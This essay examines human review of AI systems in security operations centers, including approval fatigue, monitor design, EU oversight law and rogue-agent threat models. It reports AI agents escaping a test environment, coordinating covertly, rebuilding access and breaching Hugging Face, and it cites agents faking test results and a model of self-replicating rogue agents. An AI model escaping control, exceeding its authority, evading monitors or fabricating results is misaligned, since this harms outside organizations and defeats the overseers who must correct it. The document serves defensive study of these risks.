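- **Unrealistic errors.** Analysts may catch a crude fake and miss a skilled attacker. They may also learn to recognize the tests.
- **Too many errors.** If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and the SOC plants another 20, analysts see errors 21 times as often as usual. Sawyer and Hancock's experiment suggests that this would make them more alert than they normally are.

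Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Analysts who fear for their jobs might start to reject anything unusual. That would raise their score on planted errors, so the SOC should also track how many correct actions they reject.

A planted error mainly tests whether the reviewer has enough evidence, time and skill. The SOC could test authority and effect with a drill in which an analyst tries to stop a harmless action at 3 a.m. Reid and colleagues write that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, pause its work, revoke its access to tools, and undo its actions. The drill would show whether the night-shift analyst can do these things and whether the software stops when she tells it to.

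### When agents ask faster than people can check

Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, or in greater numbers, than their overseers can follow. Reviewers who face repeated requests scrutinize them less and less until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills they need. This decline can begin long before any visible failure.

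*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the number of decisions that need approval each hour, *G*, with the number a person can meaningfully verify, *H*. If *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can examine each decision. If *G* is much greater, approval is still formally required, but the reviewer increasingly relies on superficial signals. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar argument about reviewing AI output, and specifies that the volume must persistently exceed capacity. A reviewer can catch up after a brief surge if the decisions can wait.

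Suppose agents submit 120 requests an hour to one analyst, and a proper check takes five minutes. Then *G* is 120, *H* is 12, and the analyst can't check every request properly. She could check 12 properly while the SOC records the other 108 as unreviewed. Her oversight becomes nominal if she instead glances at each request for 30 seconds and the SOC records 120 reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organization would slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

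Mitchell and colleagues argue that the reviewer's own capacity also shrinks, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals as evidence of success when they train new systems. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could produce more of them.

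One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes the task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Some of their evidence is also only distantly related to SOC work, such as self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. The decline they describe is plausible, but nobody has shown how quickly it would affect trained analysts.

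### How people approve a coding agent's actions

The most detailed figures on approvals are for Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, its default settings required users to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

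Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for commands as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, since most of the commands are probably safe. The contrast with plans isn't enough either, because people often reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with a planted error.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. If they rejected ordinary commands about as often as real users do (3% of the time), then *c* − *f* was only about 11 percentage points, which is close to nominal oversight.

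Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it could also partly reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to present the dangerous command, and people who click through requests quickly may reach 50 sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

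Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most approval requests with "auto mode," in which an AI classifier blocks actions it considers dangerous. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison, but the gap between auto mode and the testers is too large for a small bias to explain.

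The result shows only that auto mode did better than inattentive people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It also describes auto mode as no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Experienced users had already been moving away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of the agent's work between user messages.

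Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in when needed, which would be human-on-the-loop oversight. This may be right, but interruptions often have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. The interruption rate shows that people are paying some attention, but it does not measure what share of harmful actions they stop.

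Supervising a coding agent differs from reviewing security alerts because the developer set the task and knows what the agent is supposed to achieve, while a SOC analyst has to infer from logs what a stranger intended. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, but an analyst has no comparable test for a closed alert. Refusing is also riskier for an analyst, who may leave an intruder in the network by rejecting a containment action, whereas usually nothing happens when a developer rejects a command.

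Some of these differences suggest that approvals would work worse in a SOC, but SOC analysts are trained to look for attacks, and many developers aren't. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of bad actions analysts would catch. It is still a good reason for a SOC with a similar approval screen to run its own test.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online version of the provision as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people in charge of oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

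- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely

This list covers evidence, skill, authority and effect fairly well but omits time. Article 14 sets no maximum workload and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, though a lawyer could argue that oversight can't be effective if the reviewer has 30 seconds per case.

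Knowing about automation bias also gives analysts little protection against it. Bono told analysts how often the agent was wrong, but they still missed nearly half of the planted attacks.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 40% of errors, together they miss 16% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 40% when the same misleading images fool both.

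Most AI systems in a SOC probably fall outside these rules. A system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply, but *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* explains that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A system that detects intruders and also controls water pressure would not obviously fall under this exclusion. A recital guides the interpretation of the law and isn't itself binding. A security tool could also be high-risk for other reasons, for example if an employer used it to evaluate workers' behavior.

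The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, also clarifies that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Software that protects email accounts from intruders would probably not qualify.

The duties do not apply yet, even for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. A European company that buys an AI triage product in late 2026 therefore can't assume that Article 14 guarantees effective human oversight of the product.

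### Whether oversight rules can legitimize bad systems

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. For example, suppose a hospital is considering software for its SOC that would wrongly disable 50 accounts a year, which it finds unacceptable. The vendor adds an approval step, and the hospital buys the software because it assumes its analysts will catch 45 of the mistakes. If they catch 14%, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, the hospital will still have 43 wrongful lockouts a year.

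The analysts may also take the blame. *Flow-by-Flow* cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who bears responsibility for an automated system without having meaningful control over it. When the software disables the pharmacy system's account, the log will record which analyst approved it but may not record that she had 30 seconds to decide.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that the hospital might have bought the software anyway, in which case the approval step helped slightly by reducing wrongful lockouts from 50 to 43. The hospital's mistake was to assume that its analysts would catch 90% of the errors, and a rule could require it to test that assumption. A planted-error test before the purchase would have shown that the true figure was closer to 14%. The hospital could then have refused the software or given its analysts more time and evidence.

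This is a good reply to the claim that all oversight rules do harm, but it doesn't justify rules that only require a person to be present. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks organizations to define and document their oversight processes. A SOC could fully document its approval process while its analysts approve every request without reading it.

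## What endemic rogue-agent traffic would be and what has been seen so far

Endemic rogue-agent traffic would be constant, widespread hostile activity by rogue AI agents. The term comes from epidemiology, where a disease is endemic if it is always present in a population. The argument that rogue agents would make human review largely ceremonial depends on attacks that don't stop, because an analyst can catch up after a brief surge of alerts.

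Endemic rogue-agent traffic would have to persist for months or years, even after the people who first lost control of an agent had fixed their mistake. Unrelated organizations, such as a bank, a school and a hospital, would all have to see it in an ordinary week. It would also have to continue even if any one company switched off its own computers. An attack by one company's agents on one target over one weekend, however alarming, would meet none of these criteria.

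### Telling rogue agents from other attackers

Other kinds of software can cause the same sort of trouble as a rogue agent.

| Source of the activity | Who wants it to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agent | Nobody responsible for the agent | An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company |
| Agent directed by a criminal | The criminal | An agent carries out a ransomware attack |
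| Authorized agent that misbehaves | Nobody, but the agent uses access that someone gave it | A coding agent deletes the wrong files |
| Ordinary bot | Its operator, if it still has one | A program tries the same password on every server it can find |

An agent described as "autonomous" may be rogue or may be someone's tool. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in July 2026. A person presumably collects the ransom, which would make the agent a criminal's tool. An agent can also move from one row of the table to another. For example, an agent that a developer has authorized to take a test becomes rogue when it exceeds that authority and the developer loses control of it.

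A SOC can see some of these differences in its logs. An ordinary bot repeats itself, while an agent may try something new after each failure. SANS notes that the records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, were full of "agent monologues." An authorized agent on the SOC's own network will often use an account that the SOC can look up.

It is much harder to tell from the logs who runs an agent and what that person intended. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported an attack by an autonomous agent system but could not say which model the system used. The company thought the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

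Investigators need this information to find someone who can stop the agents and to know whether the agents will come back, but an analyst deciding whether to isolate a compromised server does not. It also matters for legal responsibility. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that also began as an experiment and escaped the lab, in 1988.

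### How people noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material to help them solve the test.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the findings by the IT company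 noze, gives figures of about 700 agents that joined the attack and more than 70,000 messages.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity causes an outage. Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and close the routes they know about. |
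| July 7–8 | Testing resumes. A day later, agents have a new message board and access to the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face's staff cut off network access, and the recorded activity ends. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to Hugging Face. |

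At Hugging Face, software detected the attack before staff did. The company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. Getting a person to act on it seems to have been harder. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system correlated the signals but failed to escalate the alert to the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says the correlation itself was missing, which contradicts Hugging Face's statement, but agrees that the alert didn't get the priority it needed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week."

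The attack's timing probably explains that phrase. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 recorded actions between July 9 and July 13, and noze's daily figures put about two-thirds of them on Saturday and Sunday. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

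After the attack, Hugging Face used AI again to reconstruct what the agents had done. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that this let it "match the adversary's speed." The agents were already gone by then. The faster analysis helped the company assess the damage and replace stolen credentials, but it couldn't shorten the most important delay, which was between the software's first signals and a person's decision to cut off access.

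OpenAI staff missed an earlier chance to stop the agents. Those who investigated the alert on June 27 worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board and easily traced the activity to the test, but they seem to have misjudged what it meant. The leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the significance of the message board when testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

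OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after it had ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them while responding to the attack.

Alert fatigue is a poor explanation for most of this. An analyst at OpenAI opened and investigated the June 27 alert. At Hugging Face, the alert apparently never reached the on-call team with the right priority, so nobody had the chance to overlook it.

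### Other incidents in 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. This looks much like the OpenAI case, in which agents that were supposed to attack a practice target reached a real one.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. SmarterX also reports the count of 19. About 8% of runs were affected, with an average of about two actions in each. This rate helps developers judge how often a test may go wrong, but it isn't enough to estimate hostile traffic on the internet, which also depends on how many agents are running, how many can reach the internet, and how many of their unsanctioned actions affect anyone else.

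METR has documented 44 cases of leading AI companies' agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Many of these cases, such as an agent faking a test result, would leave nothing in another organization's logs for its SOC to detect.

The attacks on outside organizations were separate episodes, and investigators traced them to known developers who could shut the agents down. They are good evidence that agents can escape and attack real companies, but they don't show that a self-sustaining population of rogue agents exists. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the METR investigators aptly called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot."

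### What a lasting population would need

Rogue-agent traffic could become constant in two ways. Developers might keep losing control of agents, so that new ones replace any that get shut down. Or rogue agents might start more agents themselves.

Suppose that λ agents escape each week from all developers together, that each stays active for *T* weeks, and that each one starts *R* further agents on average before someone stops it. If *R* is below 1, the average number of active agents is

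*N* = λ × *T* / (1 − *R*)

If ten agents escaped each week and each stayed active for two weeks (both figures are invented), 20 would be active at a time if they never started others. That number would rise to 40 if *R* were 0.5 and to 200 if it were 0.9. Once *R* reaches 1, the population can keep going without new escapes, and above 1 it grows until it runs out of computers or defenders get better at stopping it.

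So the traffic could be endemic even if no agent ever copied itself, as long as enough developers were careless. Better containment at AI companies would end that traffic but would do little about a self-copying population with *R* at 1 or above, so researchers have paid particular attention to replication.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how such a population might arise. The agents would need a copy of a model outside its developer's control, perhaps one that had been stolen or openly released. They would then have to earn or steal money, use it to get computers to run on, start more copies, and survive shutdown attempts, for example by spreading across many hidden groups of computers. METR found no decisive barrier to any of this. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

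This argument is about what capable agents could do, and it depends on their completing every step. An agent that can earn money but can't rent computers under a false identity doesn't multiply. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested some of the steps separately. The models of early 2025 could often rent cloud computers and start copies on them, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Those models are well over a year old, and the agents in the July attack were plainly much better at getting into systems and staying there, so the old results are weak evidence that today's models would fail. They still show which steps to watch.

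The agents that attacked Hugging Face met only some of METR's conditions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes them as rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found what earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

But the agents ran as part of OpenAI's own tests, so they didn't have to pay for computers, and OpenAI could cancel the test their activity served. OpenAI shut down the running copies of the model family by July 23, except for one version that it found and stopped on July 29. It is a little worrying that the developer needed more than a week to find the last one. Still, a population that its developer can shut down this way is not independent.

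*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), from the US research organization RAND, examines three measures governments could take if no developer could stop a rogue AI: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialized AI software to fight the rogue system. All three could do enormous damage, and it is uncertain whether any would work. The study doesn't show that a rogue population is likely, but it explains why independence matters so much to the definition. One company stopped OpenAI's agents in a few days, but governments facing an independent population might have only options that harm everyone.

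OpenAI instead predicts in its report that attackers will copy the methods of agent groups and use them deliberately, which it calls a credible near-term threat. Defenders could then face constant, widespread attacks by agents that criminals control. SOC analysts might hardly notice the difference from rogue agents, since the activity in their logs would look similar, but it would matter to the police, who could arrest the operators.

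### Scanning, spam and denial of service

Constant hostile traffic is not new, and people have not had to review most of it. Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014), in *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning*, monitored a large block of unused internet addresses, which hardly anyone has a good reason to contact. In one month they detected 10.8 million scans from 1.76 million computers. Some scans come from researchers, but many come from people or programs looking for vulnerable systems to attack.

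Old worms account for part of this traffic, and they show that hostile software can persist after its makers abandon it. The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found almost a million computers still infected with the abandoned worm six years after defenders had taken over the addresses it used to receive instructions. Conficker is the closest precedent for an endemic population of agents because it was persistent, widespread and independent of any operator.

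Organizations mostly deal with scanning by blocking it automatically or ignoring it. At the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied, automatic blocking handled almost half of the later alerts, but people still chose the blocking rules and investigated the few attacks that succeeded.

Spam filtering is even more automated. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million would still get through daily. Recipients report some of those, and analysts like those in Bono's trial judge the reports. Filtering removes nearly all of the work, but the messages that remain are the hardest to filter.

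In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, says it blocked about 21.3 million such attacks in 2024, or roughly 2,400 an hour. One of them, in October 2024, came from more than 13,000 hijacked devices and lasted 80 seconds. It was the largest on record at the time. Cloudflare says its systems stopped the attack without human intervention and without raising an alert. An analyst could hardly have read an alert in that time, so a SOC that insisted on approving the response would have had no defense. Cloudflare's engineers made the important decisions earlier, when they designed the system and set its limits. After an attack, investigators can look for the people who control the hijacked devices.

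### Where the comparison fails

Automation copes with this traffic largely because so much of it is alike. In the supercomputing center incident that set off 1,069 login alerts, an analyst who understood one alert understood nearly all of them. Hugging Face grouped its 17,613 recorded actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of fewer than three actions each. Many of these clusters must belong to the same few lines of attack, so an analyst would not face 6,280 separate decisions. But the actions did not all share a single pattern that a filter could have blocked.

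Agents can also respond to a defense. When a spam filter blocks a message, the spammer usually moves on to other recipients. OpenAI's agents, which were looking for particular material, kept trying. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two days after OpenAI closed the first message board, the agents recreated it "through a completely different mechanism." Conficker couldn't have done this without a new version from its developers. The Morris worm comparison also fails here, because the worm could only follow the program its author had written.

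An attacker that makes many varied attempts can also avoid triggering a response from a SOC. SANS notes that the agents' early probes each looked unimportant and fell below the threshold for escalation. A denial-of-service attack can't go unnoticed this way because it needs enormous volume to work.

This difference is easy to exaggerate, though, because people run most spam and denial-of-service operations and already change their methods when a defense starts to work. Agents mainly make such changes faster and more cheaply. They are also fallible, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' actions failed.

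Some defenses also work against many variations at once. Tech Trenches reports that Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human attacker could have found them. Fixing such a weakness stops every attack that depends on it. SANS recommends planting fake accounts and credentials, which agents can't easily distinguish from real ones. Employees have no reason to use a fake credential, so an alert about one is almost certainly real. Software could then lock the intruder out with little risk to anyone else.

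## Whether hostile traffic would outrun human review

Suppose endemic rogue-agent traffic did arrive. The argument that people's review of a SOC's defensive AI would then become largely ceremonial starts from four premises:

1. The traffic would multiply the alerts that need someone's judgment.
2. Attacks would move faster than people can approve a response.
3. Human attention would not grow to match.
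4. Overloaded reviewers would ignore alerts or defer to the software.

Speed alone could make it pointless to ask for approval before an action, even in a SOC with ten alerts a day. But an analyst could still examine a fast attack carefully the next morning. The claim that this later review would also fail depends on alerts growing beyond what analysts can carefully review.

### What twelve analysts can review

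In an illustrative example, a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day, close to the average in Vectra AI's survey, and has twelve analysts, each with six usable hours a day. A proper review takes 20 minutes. BriefGlance's *Cybersecurity's Hidden Tax* reports that as the median time security teams in a vendor survey needed to investigate and dismiss one junk alert.

Reviewing all 3,000 alerts at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. The team has 12 × 6 = 72 hours, enough for 216 alerts, or about 7%. If the analysts opened all 3,000, they would have about 86 seconds for each. With ten times the traffic, they would have less than nine seconds.

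This SOC has therefore given up on reviewing every alert even before any rogue agents arrive. Real SOCs seem to have done the same. In the survey that BriefGlance describes, manual triage takes 214 hours a week at a quarter of organizations. At 20 minutes per alert, that is about 640 alerts a week, or roughly 90 a day. The total number of alerts matters less than the number left for people to review after software filters and groups them.

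| Share of 30,000 alerts left for people | Alerts | Hours needed | Hours available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100 | 72 |
| 0.7% | 210 | 70 | 72 |

The team can't keep up if 1% of the 30,000 alerts are left for people to review, but it can if that share falls to 0.7%. With five more analysts, it could also keep up at 1%. Reviewing every alert would take about 1,667 analysts. If traffic grew tenfold again, the share left for people would have to fall to about 0.07%.

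A team that leaves 84 alerts unreviewed each day has a backlog of about 2,500 after a month. If hostile traffic were endemic, the team would have no quiet weeks to catch up.

Even a team that keeps up with its alerts may be slow to respond to them. Suppose alerts arrive at random around the clock, three analysts are always on duty, and review times vary as they do in a standard queueing model. With 210 alerts a day, an alert waits almost four hours on average before anyone opens it, because the team has hardly any slack. With 150 a day, the average wait is about 11 minutes. A SOC that wants people to respond quickly needs spare capacity, which a manager could easily mistake for waste.

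### Whether more attacks mean more work for people

Software can remove far more than 99.3% of the signals it receives. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the security company's hunting service produces 14 million leads a day but sends its customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads.

This comparison makes filtering look easier than it is. The 36,000 notifications remained after software and human hunters had sorted the leads, so people probably examined many more leads than that. A filter can also shorten the queue by discarding real attacks, as the language models in Canale's simulation did, so a team with enough time to review all 210 remaining alerts could still miss attacks.

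More AI activity doesn't necessarily mean more intrusions, either. CrowdStrike found that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads as people do, yet the intrusions it counted rose only about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. The two growth rates may not be comparable, because CrowdStrike began including automated attacks in its count. Many of these agents are probably doing authorized work for customers, since CrowdStrike warns that the increase in AI activity makes malicious activity harder to distinguish from expected AI behavior.

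These figures are evidence against the volume premise for 2026. But endemic hostile traffic would be harder to filter, because much of today's filtering removes harmless events. If the extra alerts came from real attacks, the SOC would have to block or group those attacks. Ignoring failed attempts would also be riskier. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed, but Fortune (2026) reports that together they steadily opened a path for the attack. Hugging Face told Fortune that LLM agents sharply increase the number of paths an attacker can test and "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret."

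### When many agents make one case

Suppose 500 agents attack a company and each sets off six alerts. If the agents all use the same stolen password, an analyst can treat the 3,000 alerts as one case and solve it by changing the password. If each agent has its own way in, the SOC could face 500 cases. At 20 minutes each, analysts would need about 167 hours to work through them.

The number of cases is roughly

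*A* × *s* / *g*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *s* the share that survives filtering, and *g* the average number of alerts per case. If 5% of 30,000 alerts survive, 1,500 remain. With seven alerts per case, the analysts have about 214 cases and can just keep up. With three per case, they have 500 and can't. The real difference would be smaller, because a case with seven alerts usually takes longer to review than a case with three.

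Agents that vary their behavior could keep *g* low. The small clusters of actions at Hugging Face are consistent with this, although clusters made during an investigation aren't the same as alerts in a queue. Vectra AI points out that the attack had few of the usual signs that link actions to a common attacker. No team of human operators was repeating its habits, and the agents moved the channels that controlled the attack between public services.

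Vectra AI adds that tracking by technique still works, because agents that reuse stolen credentials are doing something defenders already know how to look for. Elastic (2026) likewise describes the agents' path as familiar and matches its stages to detection rules the company already sells. This is a strong objection to the idea that varied agents defeat grouping, because even an agent that tries thousands of commands still has to get in, obtain credentials and move to other computers.

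But Elastic made this comparison after Hugging Face had published the stages of the attack, when it was easy to see which alerts belonged together. Grouping them was much harder during the attack, partly because the agents encoded the secrets they stole. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets, and investigators found the rest by reproducing the key, which was the same throughout the campaign. The key made grouping much easier, but finding it took an investigation, and a SOC can't investigate every cluster on the chance that it contains a key.

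Grouping can also hide an attack. If the software wrongly adds an alert triggered by an intruder to a case with 400 harmless ones, an analyst may close all 401 with a single verdict.

### How fast intruders move

Most figures on intrusion speed come from companies that sell detection or response. Four of their publications give results for 2025: CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

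| Vendor | What it timed | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First access to spread to another system, in criminal attacks | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
| ReliaQuest | First access to spread to another system | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft | 72 minutes in the fastest attacks |
| Mandiant (Kutscher) | First access to hand-off to another criminal group | Median 22 seconds |
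| Mandiant (Kutscher) | Time in the network before detection | Median 14 days |

SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) specifies that Palo Alto Networks' 72-minute figure applies to the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier.

Approval times are less well documented. Sagetap's *Replacing the Human in a SOC with AI Can't Beat Breakout Time* (2026), also written from a vendor's point of view, estimates that an alert passes through five stages of software, each taking five to ten minutes, before an analyst sees it. If triage takes another 30 minutes, the response can begin about an hour after the intrusion. ReliaQuest says containment takes up to 16 hours by hand and four minutes with automation, but a year earlier its manual figure was 6.3 hours. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the change may reflect which customers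 still worked by hand or how the company measured containment time.

If Sagetap's hour is typical, an average criminal intruder will have spread to a second computer before anyone approves a response, so many ordinary attacks already outrun human review. But removing the analyst would save only the second half of the hour. An AI system that decided instantly at minute 30 would still act slightly after the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data had spread. The SOC would also need faster detection, for example by software that runs on the attacked computer and can act there.

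Spreading to a second computer is also rarely the attacker's final goal. A response that took an hour would still have come before the data theft in at least three-quarters of the intrusions that Palo Alto Networks timed. When an intruder goes unnoticed in a network for 14 days, the problem is detection, since nobody has been asked to approve anything.

Google Cloud (2026) argues that the 22-second hand-off makes "human-speed triage obsolete," which is more than the figure supports. According to Kutscher, the hand-off became so fast because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The figure measures how soon the second group could start, not how soon it does damage. Kutscher advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent because a more serious attack may follow. This advice is sensible, but it increases the number of urgent alerts.

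These figures mostly describe human criminals. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The evidence on the speed of agents is thinner and mixed. Sysdig observed an agent go from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds during an extortion attack. The Hugging Face timeline that Schneier on Security quotes implies an average of one action every 22 seconds. No person could have approved a response to each action. But the attack took days, so an analyst who needed an hour to approve one good containment action could still have stopped most of it.

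### Which actions can wait

Tushar Badlani and Mohit Bansal, who both work on security at software companies, argue that the main weakness is the delay between an alert and an authorized action. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani, 2026), they propose that software handle actions that are easy to undo, such as looking up evidence, and that people approve those that are hard to undo, such as isolating a production server.

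How easily an action can be reversed depends on the organization. For example, revoking a login credential is easy to reverse if a replacement is issued automatically, but not if getting one takes a support ticket and two business days.

Urgency is a separate matter, and an action can be both urgent and hard to undo.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | End the open sessions of an account that an intruder may be using | Isolate a payment server while ransomware is spreading |
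| **Can wait** | Block an address that has only scanned the network | Erase and rebuild a computer that is already isolated |

The premise that attacks outrun human review creates a dilemma only for actions like isolating the payment server. If software acts alone, a false alarm could stop a company's sales. If it waits an hour for a person, the ransomware may reach the backups. Badlani would leave this decision to a person. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), ReliaQuest's own account of its findings, recommends isolating machines instantly when the software is highly confident of a threat. Neither rule is right for every server. The choice depends on how much harm an interruption would do, how quickly the attack is spreading, and how soon someone with authority can be reached.

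The need for speed is a weaker argument against human control for the other three kinds of action. A mistaken logout does little harm, and an analyst can take an hour to decide whether to erase a computer that can no longer communicate with anything.

### Capacity that rises and falls

The twelve analysts in the example together have 72 hours every day, but real capacity varies. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, criticize systems that choose alerts for human review based only on the alert's risk and the model's confidence, because these systems assume the reviewer always has the same capacity. They propose estimating that capacity from the conditions the reviewer is working in.

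Their example is a technician on a submarine who tracks nearby vessels and helps plan the use of weapons. In the proposed arrangement, the technician also watches a security display for nearly 1,000 devices. Some alerts are easy to fix, some need work on shore, and others come from how the system was installed and will never clear, so the technician learns to ignore the display.

The system would estimate two things from data that the submarine already records:

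- **Workload** is high if, for example, a torpedo is in the water, the crew is tracking more than 15 vessels, or the submarine has maneuvered at least three times in the past hour.
- **Exposure** to a cyberattack is higher when the submarine is communicating with the outside world.

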